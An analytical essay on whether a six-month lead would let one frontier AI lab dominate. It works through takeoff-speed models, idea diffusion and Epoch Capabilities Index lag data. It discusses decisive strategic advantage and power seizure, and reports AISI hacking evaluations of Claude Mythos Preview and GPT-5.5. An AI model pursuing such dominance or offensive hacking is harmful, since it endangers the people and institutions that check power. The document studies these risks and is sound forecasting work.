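# Whether a Six-Month Lead Would Leave Several Frontier AI Labs Competitive or Let One Dominate

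## The question and the argument for dominance

A frontier lab is a developer of artificial intelligence whose best general-purpose model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In December 2026 only a handful of companies qualify, and at any moment one of them may be somewhat ahead. The question is whether a lead of about six months would leave several labs competitive or put the leader in a position that nobody else can contest.

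International Business Times (2026), in *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, named four leaders: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Their ranking changes. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Other companies are close behind. Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, with the four leaders and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Baidu in China released a cheaper model in November. Whether any of these other companies belongs at the frontier depends on how close to the leaders a company must be to count.

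### What goes into a frontier model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gives the model the start of a sentence or a line of code, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusts the weights to make the prediction more accurate, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further, on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, until it follows instructions and can work through long tasks.

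Developing frontier AI takes four inputs: chips, algorithms, data and staff. Chips do the arithmetic, and the industry calls them, together with their data centres and electricity, compute. Algorithms are the design of the model and the method of training it. Data is what the model learns from, and the staff invent the algorithms, choose the data and keep the training runs from failing. The economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety compete for a lab's chips, since a chip answering a customer's question is not available to train the next model.

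Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A lab that doubles its chips and also finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation has six times the effective compute. Two labs can therefore be level for different reasons, one because of its chips and the other because of its algorithms. The difference affects how long a lead is likely to last, because a rival can hire an engineer who knows the leader's algorithm but still has to buy or rent its own chips. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that if every developer had the same algorithms, the main remaining difference between them would be unequal access to computation and data.

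### What "competitive" means

People who argue about how many labs will stay competitive often mean different things by "competitive". A lab may be *close in capability*, meaning its best model can do nearly everything the leader's can do on the same date. It may be *able to fund the next model*, from revenue or from investors. Or it may be *able to check the leader's power*, meaning it could, alone or with others, stop the leader from imposing its will.

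OpenAI matched the best public models in capability in late November, but commentators disagree about its finances. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Michael Parekh (2026) reports that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. He puts OpenAI's annualised revenue on course for about $70 billion against Anthropic's $81 billion, and its commitments to buy compute at about $750 billion against $895 billion. He puts both companies' value at around $1.2 trillion and calls the contest neck and neck. Eight days later, in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Igor Pejic (2026) described OpenAI as "caught in a down-round trap", a down round being a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one. Both writers see a race between two companies,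 but Parekh counts OpenAI as one of the two, while Pejic doubts its finances. If Pejic is right, a lab can match the best public model and still struggle to pay for its successor.

The mismatch can also run the other way, since a rich company with a model a year out of date can afford another attempt. A government with no frontier model of its own can also check a leading lab by seizing its data centre. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this possibility in 2014 in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

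In a unipolar outcome, one actor becomes too powerful for all the others to check. In a multipolar outcome, several actors remain capable enough to compete with and check one another. Market share alone does not distinguish the two, because a company could sell nine tenths of the world's AI and still obey the courts. Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader than a monopoly or a dictatorship. It covers any world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, including one through which many people's wishes shape the future.

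### Six months against the length of the takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on everyone else. His answer compares two lengths of time. The first, here called the calendar lead, is how long the next project needs to reach the leader's current capability. The second is the takeoff, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

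If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead finishes it before the next project begins. If it lasts decades, a lead of a few months makes little difference, because the follower's systems can always do almost everything the leader's can. The outcome is less clear for takeoffs of intermediate length. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom reads history as showing that leading projects tend to be a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. His cases were the military and space races of the Cold War, in which the gap between the superpowers ranged from one month, for putting a human in space, to five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union built the atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Lags of that size are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

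Bostrom worked through a case with a six-month lag. In his example, takeoff lasts a year. A project takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The follower starts six months after the leader, so both are in takeoff for six months and the race looks close, but the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12 and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For the three months in between, the follower's system still depends mostly on human researchers.

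The damage in this example comes from the acceleration, which Gan's model quantifies. The model uses a capability scale that runs from 0, a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The pace of progress is research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute. Productivity rises tenfold along the scale because better models help with the research, and compute doubles every six months. Gan sets the total time from 0 to 1 at 18 months, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half of the scale then takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

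Gan built the model to study how hard labs race, but it can also be used to calculate the capability gap, the difference between what two labs' systems can do on the same date. If a second lab follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is ahead by 0.1 on the model's scale at six months and by about 0.2 at twelve. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is just short of 0.3, so the gap is about seven times what it was at six months, though the follower is still six months behind. The sevenfold figure should not carry much weight, because the scale is Gan's own and the numbers describe a scenario. The gap widens because capability growth accelerates in the model, and a different scale would change how much it widens.

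No one knows how long a real takeoff would last, but in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson gave personal odds for the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming the technology arrives by 2100, he put about 10% on less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. He called the numbers unstable, and his starting point comes earlier than Bostrom's. Taken at face value, they imply a 10% to 25% chance that a six-month lead would outlast the whole takeoff. They also imply an even chance of a takeoff of three years or more, in which a six-month lead might matter little unless most of the progress came at the end. The question may soon become a practical one, as International Business Times reported in October that Anthropic's published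 timeline places recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI, in early 2027.

### The argument in five premises

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a single winner the "dominance doctrine" and describes its argument in three steps. First, automated AI research gives the first actor to achieve it a self-reinforcing lead. That lead in AI then becomes a lead in weapons and other strategic technology. Finally, the holder uses that superiority to neutralise its opponents. The paper cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". It also cites Anthropic, which predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", a prediction that can be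 tested from about now.

Much of this writing is about states, mainly the United States and China. A company is in a weaker position than a state because its rivals hire from the same pool of people and compete for the same chips, and because it is subject to a government. The argument that one lab would dominate depends on five premises.

1. **One lab gets a lead of about six months and keeps it.** A lead that passes from lab to lab every quarter gives nobody time to use it. Level scores for public models do not refute this premise, because labs also hold stronger models that they have not released.
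2. **Rivals cannot copy their way back.** Diffusion, the spread of a leader's ideas, methods or models to its rivals by any route, has to be slow, or the leader has to be able to block it. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding at once all work from one shared frontier, and none can get ahead. Dominance needs something close to the opposite.
3. **The lead compounds.** The leader's better AI does better AI research, so the leader also improves faster. In the extreme case this becomes a software intelligence explosion: accelerating progress caused by AI systems improving AI software, without needing more chips. Revenue and customers might compound a lead too, more slowly.
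4. **Rivals cannot, or will not, pay to stay.** A follower has to finance the next model while selling a worse one. Its investors may decide that second place is not worth the price.
5. **The resulting gap gives power that others cannot check.** Superior AI has to become superior force, or economic weight of a kind that rival labs and governments together could not counter.

If the first four premises hold, one lab is left alone at the frontier, which is a monopoly. The outcome is unipolar only if the fifth holds too. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all five would hold about one time in three. They are more likely to hold together than that suggests, because most of them depend on compounding. If compounding is fast enough, rivals have only months to copy the leader or raise money. They may also fall so far behind that they couldn't use the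 leader's methods even if they obtained them. Bostrom compared a lagging project to a racing cyclist who has dropped so far back that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind.

### The opposing view

The case for several survivors is that technologies usually spread. In a guest statement in Grace's post, Christiano argued that a small group with an edge still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the edge is huge, and that it tends to earn more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, equivalent to $10 trillion, to outcompete the rest of the world. The jump needed to reach that figure is smaller now than in 2014, at only about 120-fold for a company with Anthropic's current revenue. But Anthropic's closest competitors have also grown,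 and they have their own frontier models.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarizes the same outlook for the field as a whole, but disagrees with it. In that outlook, growth is continuous, many projects share in it through trade and theft, the runners-up are only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions form against whoever is in front. The "replacement doctrine", as Amadori and colleagues call it, instead rejects the fifth premise. It holds that AI will take over much human work without producing military technology that would let one actor prevail over all the others. Grace adds that a company's AI could outperform the rest of humanity without giving the company any such power, because customers would control the copies and use them for their own ends.

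Christiano conceded Bostrom's point that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without changes that fast, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

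## What it means to be six months ahead

Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in July. The first lab has a calendar lead of six months, but the capability gap between its new model and the rival's older one in January depends on how much AI improves over those six months.

People also measure a lead in ideas, meaning the training methods, design tricks and experimental results that the leader has and its rival lacks. A leader can pull further ahead in capability and ideas while its lead in months shrinks. One well-known argument for dominance went wrong because its author mistook a lead in ideas for a lead in time.

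### Three growth curves

Suppose A(t) is the leader's capability at time t, with t in years. A follower exactly six months behind has the capability the leader had half a year ago, A(t − 0.5). The ratio A(t) / A(t − 0.5) is how many times as capable the leader is as the follower. Because the calendar lead is fixed at half a year, the size of this ratio depends on the shape of the capability curve.

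Under exponential growth, capability multiplies by the same factor every year. If that factor is ten, A(t) = 10^t, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 10^t ÷ 10^(t − 0.5) = 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Because t cancels, the follower always has a little under a third of the leader's capability.

Tenfold a year is a realistic rate, since Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a study from a research nonprofit, estimates that the effective compute used for AI development has grown roughly that fast. Epoch AI's figures imply faster growth. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. For software, the Epoch AI post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies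 between 2 and 50. Its author thinks the evidence is shoddy and would not defend any particular number. Together, the two Epoch AI rates imply that effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, which makes a six-month lead worth a factor of about seven. The two ends of the software range give factors of about 3 and 16.

A model with seven times the effective compute isn't seven times as useful. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has climbed a steady 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. At that rate, a six-month lead is 7 points. The index has no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless. Ratios of effective compute are meaningful, but working out what a better model is worth to a customer or an army takes a separate argument.

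Accelerating growth can be modeled simply as A(t) = 1/(T − t), where time is in years and T is the fixed date at which the leader's curve becomes infinite. The growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, for example six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the follower is on the same curve six months behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 0.5/(T − t). That ratio is 1.5 a year before T, 7 a month before, and 27 a week before, although the lead is six months throughout. A week before T, the leader's next doubling takes half a week, while the follower's takes about three months.

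At T itself the formula gives infinity, so no real technology could follow it to the end, and whether AI will follow anything like it for a while is an open question. Economists also use curves like this to model whole economies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from an American economy eight times the size of Britain's. If both double every 30 years, the ratio stays at eight, and Britain is always three doublings, or 90 years, behind. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger economy grows faster and the ratio rises. On the curve 1/(T − t), a larger economy is one that has got further along, so a lead in size is also a lead in time.

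Growth may also level off. For example, the curve A(t) = 1/(1 + 10^(−t)) starts out growing tenfold a year and then flattens towards a ceiling of 1. Far below the ceiling, the ratio of leader to follower is 3.2, as before. It falls to 2.1 by the time the leader is halfway to the ceiling, 1.2 a year later, and 1.02 a year after that. The follower is then almost level with the leader, though still six months behind. Davidson similarly argues that once a leading country runs into the limits of technology, other countries catch up, so its lead is temporary unless it used the interval to secure something lasting.

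All these calculations make the strong assumption that the follower moves along the leader's own curve, six months behind. The follower therefore speeds up only when it reaches the point at which the leader sped up. A rival that reads the leader's papers, or receives the same new chips in the same week, speeds up sooner.

### A lead counted in ideas

In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, used a toy model to try to show how one project could pull ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes an idea, so that everyone has it, or keeps it private. A project can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones.

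Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 private ones, and ten rivals have 50 private ones each. Together the rivals hold 500 private ideas, but they don't share them, so each rival works with 1,050 ideas and the leader works with 1,100. If the leader also discovers ideas slightly faster, its private stock grows faster than any rival's and the gap widens. Kokotajlo added that the gap would widen faster still if having more ideas helped a project find new ones.

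From this he described a takeoff lasting several years, in which the leading labs stop publishing and the front-runner starts a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks might cut that lead to six months, but by then, he wrote, research would be moving so fast that six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. (With the speed-up he assumed, 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years.) He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

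In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), published in January 2021, Kokotajlo retracted a central part of the argument. He had shown that the leader's stock of hoarded ideas tends to grow, but had then treated that stock as a lead in time. A private idea keeps the leader ahead only for as long as a rival needs to come up with it or learn of it, and that time gets shorter as research speeds up.

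Suppose the leader has 100 private ideas and a rival gains 200 ideas a year from all sources. The rival needs six months to reach the leader's current position. If research speeds up tenfold for everybody, the rival gains 2,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 private ideas amount to a lead of about 18 days. The leader would need 1,000 private ideas to be six months ahead at the new pace.

Whether the leader gets its 1,000 depends on how much of its progress is its own. Kokotajlo explained this with two identical cars accelerating one after the other on the ramp to a highway. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the second enters three seconds after the first, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second sets off and about 95 metres apart nine seconds later. Yet the second car passes every lamp post exactly three seconds after the first. The cars represent the case in which every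 project keeps all its ideas private. The leader's stock of private ideas grows in step with the pace of research, so the gap in ideas keeps widening while the calendar lead stays the same.

In practice, projects publish and sell much of what they find. Kokotajlo therefore considered a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public research. Public research is like a strong wind that provides most of the acceleration for two cars, one ahead of the other. The wind adds about the same speed to each car, so the distance between them grows only slightly, but the car behind covers that distance in less time. A 40-metre gap takes three seconds to cover at 13 metres per second and one second at 40. In the same way, if the leader's stock of private ideas grows from 100 to 110 while research speeds up tenfold, its lead falls from six months to about 20 days.

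Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. But he guessed that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to dominate.

Like public research, more and better chips also help rival labs progress together, since every lab that can pay for them gets them at about the same time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model described earlier to two rival countries. In that model, a country's research speed depends partly on how much compute it has at the time.

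If two labs have equal compute and copy nothing from each other, the equations show that a six-month lead starts as a gap of 0.06 on the capability scale. When the leader reaches 1, at the end of the takeoff, the follower is at 0.61. The gap has grown more than sixfold, but the follower reaches 1 less than two months later. The earlier calculation put the follower just short of 0.3 when the leader finished because it in effect assumed that the follower's chips also arrive six months late. Equal access to chips therefore cuts the final gap roughly in half.

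A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". The answer matters because, in the example with equal chips, the leader ends the takeoff with a much larger capability gap than it began with but much less time to use it. The leader is then better placed than at the start if dominance takes one quick operation that only a far better AI can carry out, but worse placed if it takes years of building factories or buying out competitors.

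### Whether the follower speeds up too

The lead shrinks from six months to 18 days if every lab's research speeds up. If only the leader speeds up, from 200 ideas a year to 2,000, and keeps them all private, its lead grows instead. After six months it has added 1,000 ideas while the rival has added 100, so its lead has grown from 100 ideas to 1,000. The rival, still producing 200 a year, would need five years to come up with that many. The leader gains because it uses AI researchers before its rival can, and it keeps gaining until the rival has AI researchers of comparable quality.

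The effect of leaks on a lead also depends on how much they speed up relative to research. In the original post, Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a bit more frequent, because they depend on people in companies and governments, who won't work 10 or 100 times faster. A commenter on the review argued that if research speeds up and the spread of secrets doesn't, hoarding gets easier, and a leader can build up a far larger stock of secrets than anyone could in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but found it unclear whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead.

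Some arithmetic shows what would be enough. Suppose the leader keeps every new idea private and each one leaks after six months. At 200 ideas a year it has 100 private ideas at any moment, and at 2,000 a year it has 1,000. A rival working at the same pace needs six months to match either stock, so a fixed delay before ideas leak gives a fixed calendar lead, however fast research goes. If leaks speed up tenfold along with the research, the stock stays at 100 and the lead drops to 18 days. The lead is also only 18 days, at any pace, if the delay is six months but nine tenths of the leader's ideas are public from the start. What counts is the share of progress that is private, multiplied by the time it stays private. (Rivals also rediscover things for themselves, which makes the lead shorter than this.)

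In 2025, Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about how long copying would take, in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Kokotajlo held that when a country's technology advances at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers still need about as long as before to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it is obsolete. Davidson didn't see why designing should speed up more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues and can also use AI.

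Davidson and Kokotajlo had different situations in mind. Davidson was thinking of countries with similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo was thinking of one country with superintelligence and others with only human engineers. Kokotajlo accepted that if the followers had comparable AI, copying might speed up almost as much as everything else. Their disagreement then came down to the size of the capability gap between leader and follower. A follower that is close behind can copy quickly and stay close, but one that is far behind copies more slowly when it most needs to catch up.

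Kokotajlo and Davidson both expected a follower six months behind in a fast takeoff to face a large gap. Kokotajlo used the timings in *AI 2027*, which he called an "extremely unconfident best guess". In that scenario, when AI has made the leader's algorithmic research 100 times faster, a project six months behind hasn't yet reached the level of the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a leader six months ahead would have about a million times as much effective compute. He thought this might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

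At tenfold growth a year, a six-month lead is a gap of about 3.2 times. If an explosion compressed six years of that growth into six months, the same lead would be a gap of a million times, about 300,000 times larger. Davidson added that once the explosion levelled off, followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. The rest of the argument was about whether the leader could build enough robots and factories before followers caught up.

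### What the claim has to specify

People usually measure a lead as the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which they can read off a chart of test scores and release dates. The argument for dominance depends instead on how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now. Gan distinguishes the two measures. In the paper's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops improving.

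The reason is that most of this follower's progress comes from diffusion, or copying the leader, which slows as the gap closes. Suppose the gap is 100 units when the leader stops. In the simplest version of the model, the follower at first gains about 16.7 units a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, about 13% a month, so it adds only 6.6 units a month when 50 remain and almost nothing near the end. The follower therefore needs ln(1 + u)/δ months to catch up, where δ is the monthly share that copying closes and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. Here that comes to 12 months.

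The six months and the 12 are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan used them to calculate how much of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion, which is 81% in the full model. The result is sensitive to these inputs. In the simple version, if the time needed to catch up stays at 12 months, the share is 94% when the follower starts four months behind and 58% when it starts eight months behind.

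The follower's chips matter just as much. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months if the leader stops advancing, because it makes the same progress with more computing power than the leader had at the time. Gan also calculated what would happen if both countries agreed to freeze their capabilities while their chip stocks kept growing. The capability gap would stay the same, but a follower that cheated would need less time to close it: 12 months at the start of the freeze, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

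Even a backward-looking lead depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the average gap has been four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical samples. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Dividing the 8 points by the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year gives about seven months.

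Anyone who claims that one lab is six months ahead therefore has to specify which models they are comparing (released or internal), on what tasks, and what counts as catching up. To predict anything from the lead, they also need to know how fast AI will improve over those months, what share of the chips the follower has, how good the AI doing the follower's research is, and how much of the leader's progress stays private and for how long. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, the labs have equal chips, and most of their progress is public. The follower then has about a third of the leader's effective compute, and if the leader stalled, it would catch up in four or five months or sooner. Suppose instead that AI has made the leader's research 100 times faster, nothing leaks, and the follower still relies on human researchers. The follower is then behind by something like Davidson's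 factor of a million, and the gap grows every week that it hasn't automated its own research.

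## How long leads have lasted since GPT-4

The first premise of the argument for dominance is that one lab gets about six months ahead and stays there. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, labs have released enough models to check whether this has happened among public models. The fullest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though it covers only models that outsiders can test.

### From test scores to months

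Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A typical benchmark stops being useful within one to three years because models reach the top of it, according to Epoch AI. The ECI therefore links more than 50 benchmarks through item response theory, a method from exam design in which a candidate's chance of a right answer depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. In the ECI, each AI model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how fast scores rise around that point). Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to best reproduce the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

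Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that still holds, a model with a six-month lead, or about 7 points, can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long.

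A gap in points can be converted into months either by dividing it by the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year or by counting the time since the world's best model first passed the follower's score. The two methods can give very different results. On 1 September 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 161.7. Division puts OpenAI three weeks behind. The second method puts it 12 weeks behind, because Fable 5, the first model to pass GPT-5.5 Pro's score, came out on 9 June.

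Small leads are hard to measure by either method. The 90% confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is nearly three months of progress on each side of the estimate.

### Time in first place

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found that none of the 17 models that took first place between then and June 2026 stayed there for 100 days, and that the median stay was about seven weeks. The longest of these stays was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

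Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that finding in July 2026. Fable 5 has since come close to o1's total. It was still first on 1 September, after 84 days, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If Astra went straight to the top, as its test results suggest, Fable 5 led for 86 days. Astra and its successors can't have beaten o1 yet, because 5 December is only 93 days after Astra's launch.

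GPT-5.5 Pro, from 23 April, may have led for longer than o1, depending on whether it scored above Fable 5. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so models' scores can change. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points above Fable 5 in the scores behind the July finding, but 0.8 points below it in September's scores. If the earlier scores were right and no other model passed it over the summer, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 133 days.

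Counting by model also understates how long a lab stays in first place, because a model loses the top spot when its maker replaces it with a better one. In the Epoch AI scores from September, OpenAI held first place for about 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025.

A lab can hold first place for six months while the runner-up is only weeks behind, which is not a six-month lead. The same scores show how long other labs took to match each leading model. For the 16 models that set a record after GPT-4 and before Fable 5, the median wait was three months. The shortest was the 16 days between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. Only one wait was longer than six months, when no other lab beat o3 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro 216 days later. Even that is doubtful as a six-month lead, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points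 of o3 after 84 days.

GPT-4's lead is the only clear case of a lead longer than six months, and it didn't bring dominance. Anthropic took first place twice in the first half of 2024, and Google took it in March 2025. During GPT-4's lead, the frontier was advancing by about 6 points a year, less than half the later pace.

### How far behind the followers have been

The table applies the look-up method to the same Epoch AI scores, from January 2025 to 1 September 2026. Each figure is the number of months since the world's best model first passed the lab's best released model. Moonshot's figures start in July 2025, with its first scored model.

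| Lab | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Lag on 1 September 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Google | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Moonshot (China) | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| xAI | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Meta | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Mistral (France) | 8 | 20 | 20 |

A lab's lag grows daily until it releases a better model, so most of the largest lags fall just before a release. So far, a lag of more than six months has not made a well-funded lab uncompetitive. Anthropic was seven months behind in November 2025 and in first place the following June. Google was eight months behind in August 2026, partly because it had released only its smaller "Flash" models since February. By early November, its Gemini 4 Carbon led the rival index from Artificial Analysis. Meta was 19 months behind until April 2026, when its Muse Spark model cut the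 lag to five.

Chinese labs' lags have been longer and steadier. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

The minimum of four months seems to contradict the table's one month for DeepSeek, whose lag was smallest when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 scored above OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, but below o1, then one month old, so its lag is four months or one depending on which release it is counted from. Both answers are defensible because releases are so far apart.

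In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on several published tests and revived the claim that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis, placed K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It also forecast how long Chinese labs would take to reach Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of that spring, with central estimates of 8.6 months for Moonshot alone and 11 months on the trend for all Chinese models. In this forecast, as in Gan's example, the follower needs far longer to catch up than its current lag suggests, though the forecast extends straight lines through a small number of models.

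The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 is slightly longer than the three months that an earlier Epoch AI analysis found for January 2023 to October 2025. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Spring 2026 is a good test of whether a large jump in capability produces a long lead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave only a small group of organisations access. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took these scores from a chart and calculated that an 8-point gain had previously taken Anthropic about six months.

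The jump was large compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but those had trailed OpenAI's. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public one. scaling01's conversion put Mythos Preview at 161 on the public scale, about 2.5 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Half a year of Anthropic's usual progress had therefore produced a lead of about two months. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Epoch AI scored the Pro version slightly above 161.

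The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models on hacking. In its capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

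GPT-5.5 roughly matched those results. It succeeded on 71.4% of the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison, a difference within the margin of error, and it finished the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, had managed 52.4% on the expert tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability is a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, any lab that makes those gains will get the hacking ability too.

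Anthropic then moved ahead again without announcing a new model. AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in this round. The checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reasonably concludes that capability can jump between releases.

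Beyond the hacking tests, opinion shifted in the same direction. Anthropic's lead had been especially strong in coding, and Mythos seemed to secure it. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* soon described the race as more even and said GPT-5.5 was widely considered on a par with Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best generally available model.

### The leaders in November and December 2026

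The top model has kept changing since then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, soon after Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had set the standard. Results in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* suggest that which model was better depended on the task, and a single index would average out these large differences. On a difficult coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9%, followed by Fable with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%. On controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable scored 64.9%, more than twice Astra's 29.8%.

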